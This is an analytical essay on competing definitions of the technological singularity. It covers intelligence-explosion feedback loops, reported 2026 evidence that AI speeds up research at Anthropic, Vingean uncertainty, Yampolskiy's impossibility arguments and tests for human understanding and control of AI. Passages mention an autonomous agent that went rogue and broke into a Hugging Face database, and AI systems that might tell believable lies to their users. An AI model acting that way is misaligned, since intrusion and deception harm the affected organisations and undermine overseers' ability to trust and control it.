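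The chances rise down the table because each type can draw on more loops. In the robot loop, for example, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes r above 1. But the percentages are the researchers' judgements, and they assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that no regulation or conflict interferes.

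Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop could go. Software could improve by about 13 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, chip technology could add six more, and chip production another five. They equate the software gain to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, assuming that extra computing power keeps bringing the same gains in ability.

The three types would look very different to an outside observer. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres within a few years. A full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and power stations, which people could see being built. Someone who says that an intelligence explosion will cause the singularity therefore needs to say which feedback loop they mean.

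Writers who use the term "intelligence explosion" also need to define it, because specialists disagree about its meaning too. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues would apply it even if progress jumped to a much faster but steady pace when AI replaced human researchers, so r could be 1 or less.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

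Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI won't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

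That is correct, but the model above already includes it as β. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows quickly enough to compensate. In Thorstad's best example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. Research effort must therefore have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That is around five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so the history Thorstad cites as a warning implies an r well above 1. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure of five for computing power per dollar.

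The test is imperfect because the effort in question included expensive equipment as well as thinking, and AI researchers would supply only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure for thinking alone, though still probably above 1. But the test does show that falling research productivity isn't enough to settle the question.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the definition. If a tenth of a process can't go any faster, speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole only ten times as fast. In AI research the slow part might be human judgement, or waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which AI systems improve the parts of training they are good at and overall progress accelerates until the parts they can't improve limit it. The condition r > 1 would hold at first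 and fail later.

There is not yet good evidence on how severe these bottlenecks are. Cunningham and colleagues say the one attempt to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive. They also warn that many past algorithmic improvements worked best at large scale, so future ones might achieve little unless developers keep building bigger computers.

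Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. The example therefore reflects the choice of scale more than the growth of intelligence, although Thorstad can fairly ask which scale tracks the ability to design AI.

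Thorstad's strongest point is that superintelligence of the kind Chalmers describes would require the self-improvement loop to keep working across several factors of ten, which a few years of good progress can't demonstrate. Chalmers answers that the thesis only has to hold over a limited range, perhaps a hundred steps, and not to infinity. That makes the claim more modest, but it still needs evidence for those hundred steps. Thorstad's objection counts much less against the claim that the process has started, because that claim doesn't depend on how far the process will go.

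Walsh raises a different objection, that being good at a task is not the same as being able to get better at it. He observed in 2016 that deep learning had transformed speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, and that people had made every advance in the algorithms. His distinction still holds. The observation was accurate then but is now out of date, because ten years later AI systems do a good deal of the work on their successors.

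Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits, and that a computer can't solve an undecidable problem however much it improves. But those limits apply to people too, and a machine could far surpass everyone alive without solving an undecidable problem. The argument is therefore little help in estimating where an acceleration would stop.

### Whether the process has begun

Since the summer of 2026 there has been direct evidence on AI systems doing AI research, nearly all of it from Anthropic. In September the company published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models carry out. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work.

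According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at that level was under 1% in February. By August more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

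Even if one trusts Claude's rating of its own role, the rating measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. AI could lead every task while the overall pace stayed the same, for instance if people still had to wait for the same experiments to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from public figures in the same month. Staff at Anthropic had said that Claude made them about four times as productive. At the time, the best models scored roughly 16 points higher on the Epoch index than the best one available when coding agents first appeared. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or 9% more research effort per point, but the loop needs a doubling every 4.5 points to sustain itself. They also think the fourfold figure is too high. So on their estimate the loop was not sustaining itself, though it was getting stronger.

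Anthropic sets its own test in the policy that governs its safety measures. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to check.

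METR spent eleven weeks on the task and published its findings on 5 November. Its researchers compared the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

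This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but there are good reasons to treat the number with caution:

- The result depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.
- It also depends on the unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate.
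- The benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, and the best guess of Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it gives more weight to coding and to tasks that AI agents carry out. Those are the narrow capabilities that could accelerate without the broad ones.
- Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative.

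Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the details would help other companies go faster too. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met its own threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

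Reports from Anthropic's staff are more dramatic but less reliable. Users of its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these figures were accurate and the newer model were less than about 4.5 points better on the Epoch index, the gain would exceed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But an earlier review, METR (2026), criticised a similar survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that people find it hard to judge their own productivity.

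Counting code avoids that problem, but the count can also rise because the code is worse or longer than it needs to be. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's output at least doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

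If progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mainly because of AI, that would meet the company's test but would not be enough to meet the process definition. A powerful new tool can cause a jump in the pace of a company's research even if r is well below 1. The pace may then keep rising, level off or fall back, as Davidson and colleagues explain, depending on the strength of the loop. A self-sustaining acceleration must also continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout.

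The evidence supports the claim that AI now speeds up its own development, but it doesn't yet show that this acceleration causes further acceleration. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would halt further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect the pace to keep rising. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the doubling can't establish whether it does.

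Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, because people or the machines themselves might choose not to continue. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies do slow down, a flat line on the next chart would be weak evidence that r is below 1, because their decision could explain it.

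## Definitions based on the limits of forecasting

Chalmers set aside a looser sense of "singularity", in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences. Vinge put that sense close to the centre of the idea. He thought people can forecast the future only while minds like their own shape it, and that the singularity is the point at which greater minds begin to shape it and the forecasts fail.

### The story Vinge could not write

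Vinge ran into this problem early in his writing career. He never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, quotes his account, in which the science-fiction editor John Campbell rejected the story with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

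A novelist can describe a character who runs faster than any athlete by writing down the speed, but can't show the thoughts of a character cleverer than any person, because the novelist would have to think of them first. Vinge extended this argument to history. If superhuman minds drive events, people can't forecast events because they can't work out what those minds will do. By 1993 Vinge thought that even stories about travel between planets lay behind "an opaque wall across the future".

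A novelist can partly portray a mind that is only faster than a human one, by taking a month to write a reply that the character makes in a second. Vinge's difficulty therefore applies mainly to what he called strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the claim in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). In the weak form, technology that improves on human intelligence will create a future "weirder by far than most science fiction". In the strong form, one would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

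The weak form is plausible, but unlike the strong form, it doesn't define an event with a clear boundary. A future can be very strange and still partly predictable, and there is no agreed degree of strangeness at which the singularity begins.

### What chess shows about the strong form

In chess, people can measure how much better one player is than another. The Elo rating system predicts the stronger player's share of the points with the formula

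E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap between the two ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With no gap, E is 0.50. It is 0.76 for a gap of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. Over a hundred games, a player rated 800 points below the opponent can expect about one point, for example from two draws.

A player facing a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves, because anyone who could predict them all could play them and be just as strong. But the player will almost certainly lose, and the loss becomes more certain as the gap in skill grows. Against an equal opponent, a player might guess many of the moves and still have no idea who will win.

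Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue as his example when he stated the strong form, but chess is where the reasoning fails most clearly. A player below Deep Blue's level can't predict its moves but may still be able to predict other things about the game.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. He is too weak a chess player to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. For either player, he would guess the best move he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win. He compares this to having a friend drive him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will arrive.

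That prediction depends on three beliefs about the friend:

- The friend wants him to catch the flight.
- The friend can plan a route well enough.
- The friend knows the city.

The beliefs about ability would be true of a superintelligence more or less by definition, but the beliefs about goals might not be. If the friend driving him to the airport secretly wanted to take him somewhere else, greater skill at driving would make the airport a less likely destination. In chess, everyone knows that both players are trying to win, and the rules allow only three results. The chess case therefore refutes the claim that a weaker mind can predict nothing about a stronger one, but it doesn't show that people could forecast a world containing a superintelligence whose goals they don't know.

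### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky calls an observer's position in such cases "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more intelligent, the observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

Suppose an observer watching Deep Blue gives each legal move a probability before every turn. An observer with no idea what it will play could give twenty legal moves 5% each. An engineer then builds a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any position, the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

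An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer had underrated, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer therefore knows something about Deep Blue that the list of probabilities leaves out. This difference would disappear for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who could trace every line of play to its end.

Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had made it a better chess player than themselves. But they had built the machine and knew how it searched through possible games and chose between them, so they knew it would play to win.

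The article goes further and argues that people could recognise intelligence without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what it was for. Most goals require energy, so it is reasonable to expect almost any capable designer to supply it efficiently. This is a fair point, but the explorers are reasoning backwards from a machine that already exists. Forecasting what an unknown designer will build is harder, and the prediction that it will use energy efficiently is vague.

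Vingean uncertainty also does not arise in very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses. People already know the best play, so no machine can be superhuman at such a game, and there is no gap in skill to make its play unpredictable.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the limit as a formal impossibility result. By unpredictability he means that people can't reliably say exactly what an intelligent system will do in pursuit of its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

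1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out perfect prediction, and one unforeseen decision is enough to make its conclusion true. A person might still foresee 99 decisions out of 100, especially the easy ones. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability doesn't exclude better-than-random predictions, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

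Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the person predicts by thinking. Someone could instead run an exact copy of the system on the same input, get the answer first, and know the decision without being any smarter. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Those programs can't be predicted by a shortcut, but they can still be predicted by running a copy first.

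He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies even to programs with no intelligence, and engineers can still prove things about a particular program, so the theorem can't mark the arrival of superhuman minds.

Another problem with using Yampolskiy's result as a definition is that people had already built unpredictable systems by the 1990s. He correctly points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system Watson and the Go program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would do on a given turn. If unpredictable actions were enough for a singularity, one would already have occurred in chess by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

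He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows with the gap in intelligence. That holds for chess moves but not for results, since a larger gap makes the winner more predictable. In a study of cellular automata (simple grid-based programs) that Yampolskiy quotes, Israeli and Goldenfeld similarly found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one models only the large-scale pattern.

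### The 1998 debate

Critics had raised most of these objections with Vinge two decades earlier. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. This group mostly accepted that machines could reach the human level, which Vinge was used to people doubting, but attacked his claim that what came afterwards would be unknowable.

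"Singularity and Predictability", a comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated three claims in Vinge's account: progress becomes extremely fast, superintelligence appears, and people can't predict what follows. Bostrom then asked what we should say if the first two came true and the third turned out to be false. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but it matters for a definition. Someone who treats unpredictability as part of the meaning has to say that if people correctly predicted what followed, no singularity took place.

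Bostrom himself doubted that the third claim was true. Yampolskiy quotes his examples at length:

- A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour.
- People might predict the outcome in much greater detail from the values of those who build the system, because a superintelligence with those values would have the power to reshape the world to fit them.

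For example, if the builders cared only about pleasure, the world would gradually come to contain as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom conceded that it might be hard to calculate which physical arrangement would achieve this, and even harder to imagine living in it.

All of these forecasts are conditional, and nobody can check them yet. The third holds only if the builders succeed in giving the system their own values, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it different ones. Still, he gave some grounds for preferring one forecast to another, which contradicts the strong form's claim that there are none.

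He also had a practical objection. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which includes inherent unpredictability in its definition, answers a similar objection. It argues that people can expect profound changes, and so treat preparation as urgent, without knowing what the changes will be. That is reasonable, but expecting profound change is a forecast about the world after the singularity, so the reply works only for the weak form of the definition.

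The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to clarify what "unpredictable" would mean in practice. He suggested that people can predict something whenever they have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. By that standard, the 1996 American presidential election was predictable, because Bill Clinton was a strong favourite, though not certain to win. Nielsen thought people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, such as those with faster-than-light signals. They could also discover new limits without new experiments, as physicists did in 1982 when they proved, using only facts available since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. But he was not sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, which is what most people would want to forecast.

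Vinge had suggested that people would understand posthuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind and computation to help them. He expected forecasts to become gradually less certain the further ahead they reach, as they always do, with no point beyond which forecasting is impossible.

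Hal Finney, another participant, argued that even insects predict people reasonably well at their own level of detail. A butterfly treats any large animal as a possible threat and flies away, which is often the right response to a person with a net. The example is good, but such a prediction might be worth little, because the butterfly's rule doesn't help when a farmer sprays the field.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong form, though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He was prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson wrote in *Clarifying Timing Claims*, his message to the list on 7 September, that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Nine days later,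 Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That is a little harsh, since Vinge had also said something about the kind of changes to expect. But once Vinge retreated to the weak form, only the arrival of superhuman minds defined the event, and unpredictability became one of its expected effects.

### Whose horizon?

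A defender of the forecasting definition could drop the word "unknowable" and speak instead of a prediction horizon, the time beyond which an observer's forecasts are no better than guesses. People can calculate this horizon for some simple systems. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks, and prediction becomes impossible.

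A second observer knows the starting position only to a tenth of a millimetre, about a million times the width of an atom. By the same arithmetic, this observer loses track of the ball after three or four bounces. Both observers can still predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the machine. So even for a pinball, the distance to the horizon depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting.

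A prediction horizon depends on the subject and the forecaster, so a statement that it is ten years away is incomplete unless it specifies both. The United Nations projects world population into the 2080s, while AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve over the next year. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He also thought that most people had already lost the ability to predict how civilisation was developing, so the singularity had arrived for them. A superintelligence, by contrast, might forecast the decade after its creation better than people forecast the present one.

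Another difficulty is that a singularity is supposed to have a date, so its prediction horizon should get closer over time, whereas an ordinary one stays roughly the same distance ahead. Weather forecasters can predict a week or two ahead, and tomorrow they will still be able to. If a singularity were due in 2045, forecasters could predict 19 years ahead from 2026 but only nine from 2036.

This gives the definition something testable, at least in principle, because researchers could check whether the reach of good forecasts shrinks over time. Vinge offered roughly this kind of evidence. He thought science-fiction writers could once see millions of years ahead but could now hardly see past the next few decades. But he was describing what writers felt able to imagine, and no one had measured whether their earlier visions were accurate. Vinge also noticed that radical ideas, which had taken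 decades to spread when he began writing, now took about eighteen months, though he added that he might be losing his imagination with age.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that nobody would ever reach the horizon. As people became more intelligent, they would see further, still regard themselves as human, and find that the incomprehensible part of the future had moved further away. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a receding horizon. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change comparable to a chimpanzee becoming a human, or an embryo becoming a child, so that it might be wrong to speak of the same person before and after. This reason, however, defines the event by the size of the change rather than by anyone's failure to forecast it.

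### Crossing it without noticing

Even if everyone agreed on the observer and the subject, they might not be able to tell when they had passed the horizon, because a forecast made in 2026 about 2036 can't be checked until 2036. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters".

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He also forecast that systems able to work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots might follow in 2027. If the event horizon is a limit on prediction, these forecasts contradict his claim that we have passed it. He may have meant something else, such as a point of no return.

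Bostrom's comparison with a black hole suggests that people could pass such a singularity on an ordinary day without knowing it. A person who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon and is cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, but from that person's perspective "everything still seems the same as before", he told Business Insider, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026).

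The comparison fits a point of no return better than it fits a limit on forecasting. A person who falls past the horizon can't get out, but physicists can still predict a good deal about the rest of the fall, and their theory breaks down only at the centre. They can also calculate where the horizon lies from the mass of the black hole, whereas nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, whom The Week also quotes, rejects the idea that people have passed a point of no return. He argues that they could still shut the systems down, and whether he is right has little to do with how well anyone can forecast 2036.

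### The future of society and a system's next decision

Arguments about prediction often move from predicting a single machine, such as Deep Blue, to predicting history as a whole. These are separate problems, and people can fail at one and still succeed at the other.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but this didn't make the world economy any harder to forecast. In July 2026, according to The Week, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's technology went rogue and broke into a database belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was alarming because developers have to be able to rely on what their systems will do, but it doesn't show that the future of society has become unpredictable. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, saw it as a failure of security governance at OpenAI, which is a familiar kind of problem.

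Outcomes can also be unpredictable when the behavior that produces them is easy to understand. Suppose millions of AI systems trade in a market, each following a published rule simple enough for anyone to work out its next trade. The price could still be unpredictable, because every trade changes the conditions for the next one. Similarly, nobody can predict the pinball's thirteenth bounce, even though each bounce follows well-understood laws.

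A decision that nobody could predict can still be explained and understood after it is made. Yampolskiy therefore treats the unpredictability of AI decisions as related to, but distinct from, their being unexplainable or incomprehensible. Similarly, a chess player who would never have found a winning move may see why it wins as soon as the opponent plays it.

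## Definitions based on people not understanding AI decisions

Another family of definitions concerns decisions that people can't understand even afterwards: they see what an AI system decided and still can't grasp why.

These definitions are common in writing for the general public. According to *What Is the AI Singularity?*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the idea is that AI will "make decisions beyond human comprehension". Other writers add a loss of control. Mucci, in *What is the technological singularity?*, an explainer for IBM, describes a process that people could not "foresee, mitigate or halt", and innovations "beyond human comprehension or control". Becher, in *What Is Technological Singularity?*, written for the technology site Built In, describes machines improving so fast that people can no longer "understand or control them". A 2026 opinion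 piece in Fair Observer uses the same two verbs and adds that technological change can then become unpredictable.

All four sources mention understanding, three add control, and only Mucci makes failed foresight part of the event itself. The word "follow" is rarer. The writer David Weinberger used it in Wired in 2017 to describe machines whose functioning "we cannot follow, explain, or understand", but his subject was human knowledge, not the singularity. The four sources show how people now use the term, but none is an authority on what it ought to mean. Mucci even credits von Neumann with a transformation that people could not "fully anticipate or understand", although Ulam's sentence mentions neither anticipation nor understanding.

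The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a similar loss of understanding. In The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), he and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, discuss whether far greater intelligence will make the world harder to understand. A Romanian account of the conversation, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură persoană*, reports Harari suggesting that within five, ten or twenty years AI could develop systems of finance, government and science beyond humanity's collective understanding. He compares people in that future to cows, whose lives depend on markets they know nothing about. Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* quotes another interview, in which he predicts a financial system "mathematically far too complex for the human brain to understand".

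The comparison has the same weakness as Vinge's goldfish. A cow doesn't know that money exists, but people living under an AI-run financial system would know about it, and could keep records and run tests. Also, probably no one person understands all of today's financial system, so Harari's claim depends heavily on the word "collective".

### Seven failures that can occur separately

"People no longer understand AI" can mean at least seven things.

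| Failure | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to follow | Decisions come faster than people can review them | Record the decisions and give reviewers unlimited time. If they then understand them, speed was the whole problem |
| Opaque | The people who use or build the system don't know how it works inside | Ask the builders what will happen if they change one internal part, then change it |
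| Unpredictable | People can't say in advance what the system will decide | Collect forecasts and compare them with the decisions |
| Unexplainable | No explanation is both accurate and understandable to its audience | Give people the best explanation available, then ask what the system would decide if certain facts were different |
| Incomprehensible | No human could fully grasp the accurate explanation | Put the same questions to the best experts, with an exact account of the decision and no time limit |
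| Not verifiable | People can't check whether the decision is correct | Mix correct decisions with deliberately wrong ones and see whether people can tell them apart |
| Cannot be overruled | People can't stop or reverse the decision | Order the system to stop and see whether it does |

Speed is the easiest to separate from the rest. Suppose a trading program makes 1,000 decisions a second by a simple published rule, and a reviewer needs one minute to check each. Every second of trading creates more than sixteen hours of reviewing, even though no single trade is hard to understand. Becher and Fair Observer describe a slightly different problem, in which the system changes before people have finished studying it. A long enough pause in development would solve that problem.

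Opacity is a property of a system, while being unexplainable is a property of a decision, so either can occur without the other. A bank that knows nothing about the inside of a neural network could still discover, by submitting thousands of altered applications, that the network refuses everyone below a certain income. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that engineers could in principle convert any AI system into an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could read every line and be no closer to understanding a decision.

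People can often check an answer without understanding how it was produced. If a machine factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying, even if they don't know how the machine found the factors. But a bank can understand exactly why its system refused a loan and still be unable to check the decision, because it will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

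Understanding an AI's decisions is also separate from controlling it. Someone who can't follow a chess program's play can still switch it off, and analysts can read every line of a computer worm without being able to stop it spreading. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects many definitions of control, including one that describes it as something people keep or regain "especially in cases where the human is unable to successfully comprehend" the system. That definition would make no sense if people lost control whenever they stopped understanding the system.

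The test for overruling in the table can also give a false pass. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports that Harari told The Economist that people still pull the trigger in war but AI increasingly selects the targets. The button works, so people formally have control. But if the system weighs more information in a fraction of a second than a person could in a lifetime, the person may stop refusing its recommendations. A better test would be to slip in some bad recommendations and count how many of them people reject.

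### AlphaGo's move 37

These failures have little to do with one another, as one famous decision shows. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) notes that people believed the best play there was on the third or fourth line, and treats the move as a sign of intuition and creativity. AlphaGo's developers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand.

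That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. It came from a neural network trained on human games to predict human moves. AlphaGo used such predictions to decide which moves to examine, then looked ahead and judged the positions they led to. This search favoured a move that people would hardly ever play. In the fourth game Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely, and he won, but nobody concluded that his decision was beyond human comprehension.

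Going through the table for move 37:

- **Speed:** It was not too fast to follow. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply.
- **Opacity:** AlphaGo was largely opaque. Its developers knew the learning method and the search procedure, because they had written them, but they could not say what most of the numbers inside its networks stood for.
- **Prediction:** The move was unpredictable, both to professional players and to the developers.
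- **Explanation:** This depends on the standard. Go players can explain the stone's purpose in the way they explain each other's moves. An exact account would have to include the networks and every position the search examined, and nobody could use that as an explanation.
- **Comprehension:** There is no good evidence that the move was incomprehensible. Professionals thought it strange at first and soon found reasons for it.
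- **Verification:** People could check it only in part. Lara and colleagues say that later play confirmed the choice, but a strong player can win despite a poor move, and nobody can calculate the best move on a full-sized board.
- **Control:** People could have overruled it easily. A member of DeepMind's team was placing the stones.

Only unpredictability applies to AlphaGo's move 37 without qualification, and programs had been making unpredictable moves since the 1990s at the latest. Someone who cites the move as an early sign of machines that nobody can understand is mostly pointing to how surprising it was.

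### Whose understanding, how often and for how long

A definition must specify who has to fail, as well as which failure counts. The best expert in the field is a more sensible choice than an ordinary member of the public. Most people can't explain how a jet engine works or how their phone encrypts a message, so a definition based on them would place the singularity long before AI. The definition also needs to state whether it means the best individual or the best team, because a team of engineers can understand every part of an airliner even though no single engineer does.

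It is less clear whether the expert may use AI. If not, the definition rules out tools that experts will have. If so, the standard changes as AI improves, because better AI might make decisions that are harder to understand but also explain them better. The explanation may also be false. Yampolskiy warns that advanced systems could offer "highly believable lies" suited to a particular listener's mental capacity. A test of understanding should therefore require people to use the explanation to answer questions about new cases, and compare their answers with what the system does, because people can feel they understand an explanation that is false.

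A definition of this kind also has to specify how many decisions people must fail to understand. Yampolskiy's definitions refer to "certain decisions", so a single one would satisfy them. That standard is reasonable for an impossibility result but odd for a turning point in history. A percentage isn't obviously better, because it would count trivial and important decisions equally. If a system placed a million explicable advertisements a day and also set a country's interest rate in a way that no economist could follow, people would understand 99.9999% of its decisions but not the most important one.

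Finally, a failure to understand can be temporary. Mucci calls the singularity irreversible and Becher calls it a point of no return, but confusion about move 37 lasted days or weeks. A mathematician may need years to understand a difficult proof. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion by Muggleton and colleagues to use the time people spend inspecting a program as a proxy for how badly they fail to understand it. Inspection time is easy to measure, but it treats understanding as a matter of degree, so it doesn't give a date for the singularity.

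### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

Yampolskiy makes the most developed case that people will never be able to understand some AI decisions. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation of certain decisions that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He presents the two as complementary: advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and people would not understand some of the explanations it could give.

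Read strictly, the two definitions cover the same decisions. If no human can fully understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible, and vice versa. The definitions differ only if "comprehensible" means comprehensible to a particular audience, such as loan applicants, while "incomprehensible" means that no human can fully understand the explanation.

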